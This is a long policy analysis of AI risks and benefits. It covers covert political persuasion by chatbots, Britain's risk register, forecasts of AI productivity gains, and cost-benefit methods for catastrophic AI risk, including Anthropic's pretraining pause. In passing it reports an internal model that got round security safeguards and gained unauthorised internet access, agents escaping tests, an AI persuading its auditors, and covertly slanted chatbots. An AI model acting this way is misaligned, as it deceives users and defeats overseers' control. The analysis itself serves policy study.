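A company that secretly told its chatbot to favour one side would probably have little effect on most voters, because they seldom discuss politics with it. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis from late September 2026, weeks before the US midterms, in which about one in 200 American conversations with Claude mentioned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 included a request for advice on how to vote. The company could make its chatbot raise politics more often, but users would then be more likely to notice. Even in the experiment, people with the covert chatbot rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues still accept that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election.

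With an effect of 21 points, a campaign that persuades openly would need to talk to only about one voter in twenty to gain a point overall, but those voters would have to agree to a long conversation about politics. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. AI's clearest advantage is in getting people to accept a message. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. Advertisements, however, reach people who did not ask to see them.

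Voters may also object to AI campaigning. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research does not examine whether voters consider it legitimate. Even so, campaigns are reportedly trying AI for two-way text conversations with voters.

Neither of the two main experiments measured real votes or support for a candidate. Other researchers found that a chat of about six minutes moved Americans' support for candidates by nearly 4 points out of 100, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*. The studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but this is well below the shift of about 13 points that AI produced on British policies. People may hold their views on candidates more firmly, which could explain the gap.

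The experiments also left out opposing messages, so they can't show whether two campaigns with equally good AI would cancel each other out. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if they did, the companies that build the models would gain power, because they could decide which positions the models will argue for. Private conversations are harder to answer than advertisements, since rivals can't see them. The danger is greatest in a country whose government controls every chatbot and news channel, because hardly any opposing messages would get through.

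Neither study tested attempts to persuade ministers or generals, though the Code's definition includes people who make high-stakes decisions. During a crisis, an attacker might need to mislead only one official for an afternoon. An AI system with the wrong goals could also try to persuade the people who audit it. These cases may be a better reason than elections for listing manipulation alongside weapons, but there is much less evidence about them. Officials have advisers and may be harder to fool than survey participants.

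### Britain's entry on democratic interference

Ministers announced tougher checks on company donations and a cap on overseas donations a week before democratic interference was added to Britain's risk register, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026).

The interference covered by the entry, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, includes attacks on election infrastructure, harassment of candidates or voters, leaks of hacked information, a worsening of the online information space, and any foreign involvement in these. None of these requires AI. Persuasion by chatbot would be one of many causes of a worse online information space.

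Officials will find this risk hard to score. Some foreign interference goes on all the time, so the likelihood score depends on how serious a case they choose. None of the register's seven measures of impact covers whether an election was fair, and the closest are public behaviour and security. An operation that changed an election result without causing unrest could therefore receive a low impact score, even though it damaged democracy more than a riot would.

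### Harm without an incident

Velez and colleagues could estimate the effect of covert persuasion only because they had a randomly chosen comparison group. Even with 2,566 people completing the final survey, they estimated a shift of 1 point, with a plausible range from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 points in the intended one. A real election has no such comparison group, because voters on all sides use the same few chatbots. A hidden slant in those chatbots could decide a close election, and no one could prove it. The losers of any close election could also blame AI without proof, which would damage trust in the result whether or not they were right.

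Surveys can track public trust in politics, which the motion for a debate scheduled for June 2026 named alongside disinformation and foreign interference (House of Lords Library, 2026). Scandals and recessions also lower trust, however, so a fall would be weak evidence of AI's effects.

It is easier to check what a chatbot tells people than what they believe afterwards. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors put the same questions to chatbots repeatedly and look for answers that become more political. Some cases are obvious without an audit, such as in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball. Finding a subtler slant would take systematic testing. But if a company had ordered the slant, a specific person would have given the order on a specific date, so a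 law could treat giving the order as the incident. Prosecutors would then not have to show that any votes had changed.

Audits are less useful against a foreign state that runs its own model behind fake accounts, because auditors may not know which accounts to question. Governments then depend partly on threat reports from technology companies and independent monitors. Tisler (2026) writes in *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* that these reports offer only "a glimpse" of how foreign adversaries are changing tactics.

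MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* objected that the second draft of the EU Code left developers a lot of room to judge whether election manipulation had reached the required level. Under the final Code, developers still set their own criteria for acceptable risk. If they test only how persuasive a model is, almost any frontier model will look dangerous. Velez and colleagues recommend also measuring how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use, which developers are well placed to do because they hold the conversation records.

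## What governments expect to gain from AI

AI persuades people largely by explaining a subject quickly and fully, and governments hope to use the same ability in schools, hospitals and offices. In November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said AI could add up to £38 billion to Britain's output each year and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Both figures are the top of a range, and the corresponding low figures are about £12 billion and £119 billion.

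### What officials count as a benefit

Productivity, or output per hour worked, gets the most attention because economists can put a price on it. British productivity is about 20% below the American level, according to the UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026). Around 70% of British workers are in occupations with tasks that AI could perform or improve, compared with about 60% in the United States. AI is more likely to help about half of these British workers, but it may take over work the other half now do.

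In the Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a technology minister, also named scientific innovation and public service reform as benefits of AI. Money is a poor measure of both. An earlier cancer diagnosis can save a life while adding little to GDP, so the committee's £400 billion figure leaves out some of what people would value most.

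The national security benefits are even harder to value in money. Narayan told MPs in July 2026 that Britain would have to accept "very significant compromises" in its security if it gave up on having or buying frontier AI for uses such as defence, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). These benefits also depend on other governments. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, pointed out in the same session that the United States had recently delayed Britain's access to some advanced models.

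AI can also protect people from AI-enabled attacks, as in the government pilots that used it to find weaknesses in official systems. This benefit is easy to overstate. If defensive AI prevents £1 billion of damage that attackers could only have done with AI, the country is still worse off than if neither side had the technology, because it has paid for the defence. A vaccine developed with AI against a natural disease is a clearer gain, because the disease would exist without AI.

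### The committee's arithmetic

The committee started from *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (2025), in which the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and colleagues estimated that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in Britain and the United States over ten years. The committee's £38 billion is 1.3% of a British economy of about £2.9 trillion. Compounded over ten years, that rate would make the economy 13.8% (about £403 billion) larger than it would be without AI. At 0.4% a year, it would be 4.1% (about £119 billion) larger.

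The words "each year" can mislead. Output would be £38 billion higher in the first year, about £76 billion higher in the second and £403 billion higher in the tenth. The £400 billion is the gain in the tenth year alone, and the total over the decade would be about £2.2 trillion. That total is more than five times the low end of the range from BCG, a consultancy, which also gives a figure of £400 billion for Britain but means the whole decade.

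The 1.3-point figure, the top of the joint range, is probably for the United States rather than the UK. The government's assessment cites the same OECD research but gives a range of 0.4 to 1.2 points for the UK, "second only to the US" in the G7. At 1.2 points, the committee's two figures would fall to £35 billion and £370 billion.

The calculation also treats growth in output per hour as growth in total output, which is correct only if total hours worked stay the same. If AI raised output per hour by 10% but hours worked fell by 5% because firms needed fewer staff, total output would rise by only 4.5%.

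### How the OECD economists built their estimate

Filippucci and colleagues multiplied three numbers: how much AI improves a task, what share of tasks it can improve, and how many firms will use it.

They used an improvement of 30%, the average of the three most precise results from experiments with workers. Individual studies had found gains from about 14% in customer service to 56% in coding. They then counted the share of tasks that language models from 2023 could speed up significantly, either alone or with extra software built on top. This share was 50–80% in finance, information technology and professional services, but only about 10–30% in farming, mining and construction.

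They then estimated how many firms would use AI in their core business, not just for occasional tasks such as drafting an email. Comparable British data did not exist, so they inferred Britain's current figure from its digital infrastructure, skills and mix of industries. They assumed that adoption would follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then levelling off. The slow scenario is based on the spread of electricity, the medium one on computers and the internet, and the fast one on mobile phones. By 2034, between 30% and about 60% of firms in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States would be using AI in their core business.

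In a simplified example with invented figures, if AI can improve 40% of tasks by 30% each and is adopted across 40% of the economy, the overall gain is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 4.8%. Over ten years, that is a little under half a percentage point a year.

The top of the range requires both the fast curve and the more capable software. Britain would then gain about as much as computers and the internet added to American productivity growth during the 1990s boom, 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year. Even then, an S-shaped curve would put most of the gain in the later years, so £38 billion in the first year is unlikely.

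The formula has no term for inventions, so if AI speeds up research across the economy, the true gain could be far above 1.3 points. The formula also has no term for harm, so the estimate would be the same whether or not AI caused a catastrophe.

### Lower estimates

The US Congressional Budget Office expects much smaller gains. Its February 2026 forecast is that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth until 2036, according to AEI, an American think tank. The OECD economists' estimates for the US are four to thirteen times as large. Under the budget office's forecast, US output in 2036 would be 1% higher than without AI, a gain Fortune (2026) valued at potentially several hundred billion dollars.

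Politicians have reasons to prefer higher estimates of the gains from AI. Kitco's *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says* (2026) reports that an expected productivity boost from AI is central to the Trump administration's case for lower interest rates. The administration forecasts overall economic growth of 3.0% a year, while the Congressional Budget Office forecasts 1.8%.

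Britain's fiscal watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility, thought AI could raise productivity growth by as much as 0.8 percentage points within ten years. It called the effect highly uncertain and expected most of it in the second half of the decade, according to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025). If the boost rose in equal steps to 0.8 points in the tenth year, the economy would end the decade about £130 billion larger than it would otherwise be, a third of the committee's headline figure.

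The UK government's *AI Skills Boost*, an explainer for a training programme, projects a much faster gain. It draws on the OECD paper to estimate an uplift of £117 billion in 2030. At the bottom of the OECD range, Britain would need about ten years to reach that figure.

Academic estimates vary just as widely. World Commerce Review's *Should AI stay or should AI go?* cites several forecasts of 1 to 1.5 points a year, including one from France's official AI commission, alongside about 0.1 from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel-winning economist at MIT. Filippucci and colleagues adapted Acemoglu's method, so the gap comes mainly from different inputs. Acemoglu expected firms to use AI profitably on only about 5% of tasks within ten years, compared with 16% in the simplified example above. Using 5% in that example cuts the gain over the decade from 4.8% to 1.5%. Acemoglu also assumed a smaller saving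 on each task.

The table applies the committee's method to each rate. The first row borrows a rate that the forecasters worked out for the United States.

| Extra growth a year | Who uses the rate | Extra output in year one | Larger economy after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | Acemoglu; the US budget office | £3 billion | £29 billion |
| 0.4 points | Filippucci and colleagues, bottom of range | £12 billion | £119 billion |
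| 1.2 points | UK government, top of range | £35 billion | £370 billion |
| 1.3 points | Commons committee, top of range | £38 billion | £403 billion |

A government estimating what it would lose by being careful about AI could find support from reputable economists for almost any figure from £29 billion to £403 billion.

### Forecast and measured gains

US Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) examined economic data in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* and found that AI's effect on overall productivity growth appears small so far. American productivity has picked up in recent years, but they attribute this mostly to causes that predate generative AI. They also found that demand from data centres and higher software prices had already pushed up inflation. They still think large, lasting productivity gains are likely.

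The UK government's assessment also contrasts strong results in experiments with weak evidence from whole firms. Writers and programmers finish set tasks much faster with AI, and in one field experiment individuals with AI produced work as good as that of two-person teams without it. Among British firms that use AI, 56% reported higher productivity, but this was their own assessment. Experiments usually set clearer tasks than real jobs do, and firms need time to reorganise their work around a new tool, which can temporarily lower productivity. Most of the experiments also predate AI agents, so they may understate what current systems can do.

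Schools and universities provide a good test of AI in public services, because they already measure results. Three randomised trials of AI tutors, all reported in 2026, point in different directions:

- In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress, according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (2026). Stronger students gained the most.
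- In 18 middle schools in Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low found in *One Click Away* (2026) that the learning site Khan Academy produced small gains with an AI tutor, much like those it produces without one. Students seldom used the tutor.
- At an American university, access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, as Liu and colleagues found in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (2026), which compared sections of the same course taught by 30 instructors.

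A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. In a class of 100, the gain in Sierra Leone would move a student from the middle up to about 60th place, counting from the bottom, while the loss at the university would move a student from the middle down to about 36th.

The trials differ in country, age group and product, so they cannot show which tutor is best, and Google was testing its own tutor. The results may differ because a teacher kept the students in Sierra Leone working, while some university students relied on the tutor instead of thinking for themselves. The Tennessee result exposes a weakness in economic forecasts that count a firm as an adopter once it uses AI in its core business, because a firm can buy a tool that few of its staff use. British surveys found that in firms that have adopted AI, fewer than a third of employees use it. The university trial also suggests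 that using AI does not always help.

### Which benefits need frontier models?

The OECD estimate assumes language models from 2023 with better software around them, so gains of that kind don't require next year's most dangerous model. BCG considered only current capabilities and estimated a gain of 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points a year for Britain, which on the committee's method would make the economy £89 billion to £242 billion larger after ten years. BCG sells advice on adopting AI, so it has no obvious reason to understate the gains from existing AI.

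British policy largely fits this view. Narayan told MPs that most of the government's effort goes into spreading AI through the economy, and that it is not spending large sums on a British frontier language model. The exceptions are a few chosen areas, such as drug discovery, new materials and mathematics.

The case for needing frontier models is stronger in science. Carollo and colleagues cite OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a sign that AI is speeding up research. But their other examples include AlphaFold, a specialised tool for predicting protein shapes rather than a general-purpose model. National security also requires frontier models when an opponent has them, because last year's model may miss flaws that this year's can exploit.

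The two groups of benefits are connected, because today's ordinary models were at the frontier a few years ago. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. Some of the research behind these gains also produces more capable models, so a government that stopped all frontier research would probably slow the fall in the price of ordinary AI. Delaying the release of one model would have a much smaller effect.

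### Benefits delayed and benefits lost

A safety rule can delay a benefit without destroying it. If a rule held back all use of AI in Britain by a year, each year's gain would arrive a year late. Over the decade, the country would miss out on an amount equal to the tenth year's gain, which the committee puts at between £119 billion and £403 billion.

No serious proposal for testing frontier models would delay all AI. If a rule delayed only the newest models by three months, and those models supplied a tenth of the gains, the cost over the decade would be about £10 billion at the top of the range and £3 billion at the bottom. The one-tenth share is a guess, but the example shows why an estimate for all AI should not be used as the cost of a rule that covers only a few models.

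Some delays cause permanent losses. A patient who dies a year before a new drug arrives gains nothing from it, and a country can lose an industry to a faster competitor. In February 2024, a House of Lords committee concluded that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. It warned that Britain could fall behind and come to depend on foreign technology companies, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). Britain now depends on American models, but a frontier AI law can't be the cause, because Britain passed none in the meantime.

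### Do safety rules speed up adoption or slow it down?

The Commons committee thinks that safety rules would help growth. It argues that Britain will get the benefits only if AI spreads through the economy, which requires public trust, and that people will not trust AI while agents keep escaping from tests. In a Lords debate in June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), one peer also argued that regulation is "not antithetical to growth", but acknowledged the fear that Britain would repeat the damage regulation had done to innovation in Europe.

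The committee's view has some support. Blair McDougall, a business minister, told MPs in July that British firms' use of AI was widespread but shallow, and that this was partly "a trust issue". *Business Perspectives on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the lobby group Business at OECD, similarly calls for trust to be at the centre of AI's development. Companies have an interest in light regulation, so their agreement that trust matters is some evidence for the committee's view, though it doesn't show that they want a law.

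But firms have other reasons to hold back. One MP recalled hearing at Newcastle University that a household-name company had asked the university to "give us AI" without knowing what it wanted. In the government's figures, only 14% of the smallest businesses had adopted AI, compared with 36% of large ones. A lack of time or skills could explain that gap just as well as mistrust. Carollo and colleagues found that adoption was growing rapidly in the United States, which has no comprehensive federal law on AI safety.

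The committee's preferred estimate does not support its argument either. Filippucci and colleagues estimated British adoption from infrastructure, skills and industries, but not trust. By the committee's method, the gap between their low and high estimates is worth £284 billion after ten years, but it reflects better software as well as faster adoption. Greater trust could therefore account for only part of it, even if a lack of trust were the only thing holding firms back.

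People also mean different things by trust. A solicitor who avoids AI is probably worried about invented cases and client confidentiality, and a law to stop AI from helping terrorists make nerve agents would do little about either. Frontier safety rules do more for growth by reducing the risk of a public backlash than by reassuring such users. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany sped up the closure of its own nuclear power stations, although none had failed. A disaster involving one AI company could similarly turn voters against all AI companies.

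How much a rule slows AI adoption depends on who has to follow it. Duties on every business that uses AI would burden small firms most, and these firms already adopt it least. Requiring a few developers to test their most capable models would cost a British law firm almost nothing, unless the developers responded by withholding those models from Britain.

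## Methods for weighing catastrophic risk against benefits

A government that delays frontier models gives up some economic growth in return for a lower chance of disaster. Officials usually compare gains and losses like these by converting both into money, as they do for roads and flood defences. The method is harder to apply to AI, partly because the possible losses are so large that they can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

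### Probability times loss

Cost-benefit analysts value an uncertain harm at its expected value, meaning its probability multiplied by the size of the loss. A 1% chance of an attack that would kill 1,000 people has an expected loss of ten deaths. A rule that halves the chance prevents five expected deaths, and it is worth having if it costs less than the value placed on preventing them.

Britain's transport department values preventing one death at £2.153 million in 2024 prices, according to *HM Treasury Green Book Cost-Benefit Analysis Primitives* (Coverdale, 2026), the manual for a software package that follows official methods. The figure reflects what people would pay to remove small risks of death, not the price of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people each faced a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying in an accident, and each would pay £21.53 to remove it, together they would pay £2.153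 million to prevent one death on average.

Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American policymakers value a statistical life at about $10 million. The same safety rule could therefore pass a cost-benefit test in the United States and fail one in the United Kingdom, where the value used is lower.

### Discounting

A safety rule usually costs money now and prevents harm later. Officials discount the later benefit by dividing it by (1 + r)^t, where r is the annual discount rate and t is the number of years until the benefit arrives. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* justifies this on the grounds that people prefer to have things sooner and that future people will probably be richer, so an extra pound will mean less to them.

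The Treasury cut its main discount rate from 3.5% to 3% on 28 October 2026. This raised the present value of a £1 million benefit in 30 years from about £356,000 to about £412,000. The cut followed an independent review, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), which also reversed the effect of catastrophes on the rate.

The old discount rate included an extra percentage point for catastrophic risk, because a disaster might wipe out a project's benefits before anyone enjoyed them. That makes sense for a bridge but not for a project meant to prevent the disaster. Freeman and Groom instead subtract 0.5% for rare disasters, because society would be poorer after one and would value any help more. Their formula adds 0.5% for impatience to 1.875% for rising incomes, then subtracts the 0.5% for disasters. They round the result up to 2% and add a percentage point for the ordinary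 risks of public projects.

They also recommended a discount rate of only 1.5% for "social insurance" projects, which pay off most when society is worst off. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks, and preventing an AI catastrophe looks similar. At 1.5%, £1 million in 30 years is worth £640,000 today. But the October guidance, as Coverdale quotes it, tells officials they "should not use different discount rates for different types of proposals".

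Discounting reduces the weight of future deaths less than that of future money if officials also raise the value of a prevented death as incomes grow. Freeman and Groom consider about 2% a year an acceptable default for growth in health values. On that basis, a death 30 years from now counts for about three-quarters as much as a death today.

### What a six-week delay would have to achieve

When officials don't know how likely a catastrophe is, they can use break-even analysis. They calculate how much a measure would have to reduce the risk to justify its cost, then judge whether a reduction of that size is plausible.

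Suppose that a government makes developers wait six weeks before they train or release new models. The example makes these assumptions:

- AI raises annual output by £38 billion in the first year, £76 billion in the second and so on, following the upper estimate of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.
- The wait sets back all of AI's gains by six weeks, including gains from models that people already use.
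- Nobody makes up the lost output, and the count stops after ten years.
- A prevented death is worth £2.153 million, and there is no discounting.
- The disaster would strike Britain within a few years, and deaths are its only cost.
- The wait removes some of the risk permanently and creates no new risk.

Six weeks is 6/52 of a year, so output is about £4.4 billion lower in each year, or £44 billion over the decade. At £2.153 million per death, that is equivalent to about 20,400 deaths. To break even, the wait must cut the chance of an event that kills 100,000 people by about 20 percentage points, or the chance of an event that kills 10 million by about 0.2 points.

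| Assumptions | Cost over ten years | Cut needed, 100,000 deaths | Cut needed, 10 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| As listed | £44 billion | 20 points | 0.20 points |
| Lost output discounted at 3% | £37 billion | 17 points | 0.17 points |
| Gains grow by £12 billion a year | £14 billion | 6.4 points | 0.064 points |
| Only a tenth of the gains are delayed | £4.4 billion | 2 points | 0.02 points |

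The £38 billion is slightly above the annual range implied by the government's own estimates. In October 2026 Narayan told an MP that AI adoption and data investment could add £55–140 billion to the economy in 2030, but called the estimates "hugely uncertain". If those gains build up evenly over four years, they grow by about £14–35 billion a year.

Few people would put the chance of any such disaster as high as 20%, so it is hard to believe that a six-week wait could cut it by 20 percentage points. A cut of 0.2 points is easier to believe. For someone who thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will kill 10 million people, the wait would have to remove a tenth of that risk to be worthwhile, or a hundredth if it delayed only a tenth of AI's benefits. The economic case for waiting therefore depends almost entirely on the largest disasters.

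The assumption that the wait removes risk permanently is also doubtful. If developers do nothing differently during the six weeks, the disaster may come six weeks later. If only British developers wait, it may not be delayed at all.

### Anthropic's six weeks

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security guarding its trained parameters. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed training in September after an internal model got round security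 safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research, so it can start the run in January with better methods.

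This forecast reduces both the cost and the benefit of delay in the break-even calculation. If useful capabilities also arrive only three days late, the cost to Britain falls from £44 billion to about £3 billion, even if the delay affects all of AI's gains. The delay would then break even if it cut the chance of a 10-million-death event by about one in 7,000.

The number of days is also a poor measure of what Anthropic was trying to achieve. If its engineers use the time to make the parameters much harder to steal, the risk falls even if dangerous capabilities arrive on schedule. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would use its computers for later stages of training anyway. If so, the company gave up little by delaying, and the delay is weaker evidence of how seriously it takes the danger.

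Amodei also announced a second measure, which may matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better ones. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model of AI progress and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. At least in that model, a short wait after every new AI system slows progress more than a longer delay to a single system.

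### When nobody knows the odds

Economists distinguish risk, where people know the odds, as a casino owner does, from uncertainty, where they don't. A minister deciding about frontier AI mostly faces uncertainty. One adviser might put the chance of a 10-million-death event at 0.01% and another at 1%. The expected loss is about £2 billion using the first estimate and £215 billion using the second, so the answer depends largely on which adviser the minister chooses.

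Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the danger from AI depends on how carefully people build it and how societies govern it, and he objects to treating the probability of disaster as fixed. His point is useful because a cost-benefit analyst needs to know how much a safeguard changes the risk, and that change can be easier to study than the total risk. For example, testers can measure what share of dangerous requests a filter blocks without knowing how many terrorists exist.

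Amodei also thinks that the right choices can make the risks "very small", a conclusion that suits his company, which sells AI. Lifland disagrees, and thinks that making the risks that small would require many years of slowdown. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks it would probably also require an international agreement.

### Weitzman and the largest losses

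Unlikely events can dominate an expected value if they are large enough. Suppose that each tenfold rise in the death toll makes an event only five times less likely:

| Deaths | Chance each year | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 500 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 40 |
| 1 million | 1 in 12,500 | 80 |
| 10 million | 1 in 62,500 | 160 |

The bottom row accounts for more than half of the total, although analysts would have the least evidence for it. The result also depends on where they end the table, because if they added a row for 100 million deaths, that row would dominate instead.

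In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed, in work on climate change, that the expected loss from a catastrophe can be infinite under some conditions. People have to estimate the chance of extreme events from very few observations. Because their estimates may be wrong, they should treat extremes as more likely than a simple reading of the data would suggest. The probabilities then shrink only slowly as the losses grow, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. Weitzman also assumed that each further loss does more harm as people approach destitution, with no upper limit. If the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, the expected loss is infinite. In that case, society should give up almost everything it has for a slight reduction in the risk.

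Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem" and did not recommend acting on it literally. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that it holds only if the harm from losses can grow without limit and extreme events are likely enough. Under those conditions, the theorem would require unlimited spending to prevent asteroid strikes and engineered diseases as well, and no government can spend everything on each of them. Frontier AI could also help prevent some of those disasters, so delaying it has an extreme worst case too.

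These objections rule out the infinite answer, but an official who considers only the most likely outcome of frontier AI would still leave out most of the risk. Analysts can avoid infinity by capping the worst loss. The cap may then determine the result, so they should publish it and show how the result changes with different caps.

### Pricing extinction

The £2.153 million figure is based on what people would pay to avoid small risks of death, and it does not apply to certain death. Somebody who would pay £21.53 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying would not usually agree to die for £2.153 million. Multiplying the figure by Britain's 70 million people gives about £151 trillion, or 52 years of national output, which nobody could pay. Analysts can still use the figure for a small change in the chance of extinction, because each person's risk changes only slightly.

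Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. The Treasury's method mostly leaves them out. Officials stop discounting after 125 years because, according to the guidance Coverdale quotes, discounting "is not an analytically meaningful technique" beyond that point. Freeman and Groom recommend a separate, explicit analysis of welfare for such long periods.

Longtermists, who think that the welfare of future generations should weigh heavily in decisions today, see this as a serious omission. If trillions of people could live in the future, even a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk would save millions of expected lives. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, point out that this argument goes too far for a democracy, because it would justify reducing the risk even if people alive now had to make extreme sacrifices. They argue that governments don't need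 it, because standard cost-benefit analysis, applied consistently, already implies that they should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should use an AI that makes it richer but might destroy it. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by g = 10% a year and carries an extinction risk of δ = 1% a year. Society can use AI for T years and then stop, keeping what it has gained. It chooses T to maximise

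e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

The first part is the chance of surviving T years. In the second, c₀ is today's consumption, which grows for T years, and u converts consumption into wellbeing. Using AI for longer raises the second part and lowers the first. The best moment to stop is when the two effects balance:

u(c) / [c × u′(c)] = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured as a multiple of what a person consumes in a year. In it, u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from a little more consumption. Jones puts the multiple at about 6 today. The right side is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. As people get richer, they value an extra pound less and staying alive more, so the multiple rises, and society should stop when it reaches 10.

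How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra income loses value, which economists measure with a number called γ. When income doubles, an extra pound is worth half as much if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2 and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1.25 | 13 | 3.8 | 13% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
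| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

A society with a γ of 1 would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With a γ of 2, it would stop after less than five years. The row for 1.25 applies Jones's formula to the value of γ that the Treasury adopted in October 2026 for its discount rate. This small increase in γ, from 1 to 1.25, cuts the acceptable risk from 33% to 13%.

If δ is above about 1.7% a year, society should never start using AI, because g/δ is already below 6 and even the first year of use is not worth the risk. This cutoff is the same for every γ.

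γ matters again for a single gamble in which AI will either kill everyone or make everyone unimaginably rich. With a γ of 1, wellbeing has no ceiling, so a large enough fortune could justify almost any risk. With a γ of 2, wellbeing has a ceiling about one-sixth above today's level, and society should refuse any gamble with more than a 14% chance of extinction. With a γ of 3, the limit is about 8%. Choosing between these values is partly a judgement about how much money can improve a life, which facts about AI would not settle.

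In Jones's second model, AI can also extend people's lives, and they should accept more risk if it does. Someone with 40 years left to live who could have 80 would break even at a 50% chance of immediate death, if the extra years were as good as the others. This makes medical progress much more important to the argument than GDP. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But the break-even calculation counts only people alive today, and a society that cares about its descendants should accept far less risk.

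Houlden, in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, also objects that people would still get richer without AI, only more slowly, which weakens the case for taking the risk. Houlden also examined when a pause would be worthwhile and, after correcting a coding error in August 2025, found that some pauses were.

The simple model also assumes that society can only use AI or stop, with no way to make it safer. This poorly describes the choice governments face, and Jones's later paper addresses this limitation.

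### How much to spend on safety

In that paper, Jones multiplies the American value of a life, $10 million, by a 1% risk of death to get $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per head. If the risk is spread over the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In a fuller model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was worthwhile in most of the cases he examined, even when he gave no weight to future generations.

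Jones compares the catastrophic risk from AI with Covid-19. The United States effectively gave up about 4% of its GDP, through reduced economic activity, to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large.

With the British value of a prevented death, the same 1% risk justifies spending about £21,500 per person. Spread over 20 years, this is about £75 billion a year, or 2.6% of output, roughly half the American share. Jones's more cautious figure of 1% of output would still be £29 billion a year. The two British programmes on AI biosecurity and agent incidents have a total of £115 million. In the break-even example, the six-week delay costs about 0.15% of this year's output each year, so even a pessimistic estimate of its cost is well below what Jones would spend.

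Money may not buy much safety. The field has a limited number of experienced researchers, so a sudden £29 billion would probably go largely on higher salaries and weak projects. Jones allows for this by making the answer depend on how effective the spending is, but nobody has measured that well. His result strongly supports spending much more than governments do now, but gives little guidance on the exact amount.

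### Precaution and maximin

Some critics would stop trying to estimate probabilities and base decisions on the danger itself. The weak form of the precautionary principle, which few people dispute, is only that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify inaction on a serious threat. The strong form prohibits a risky activity until those who want to pursue it have shown that it is safe.

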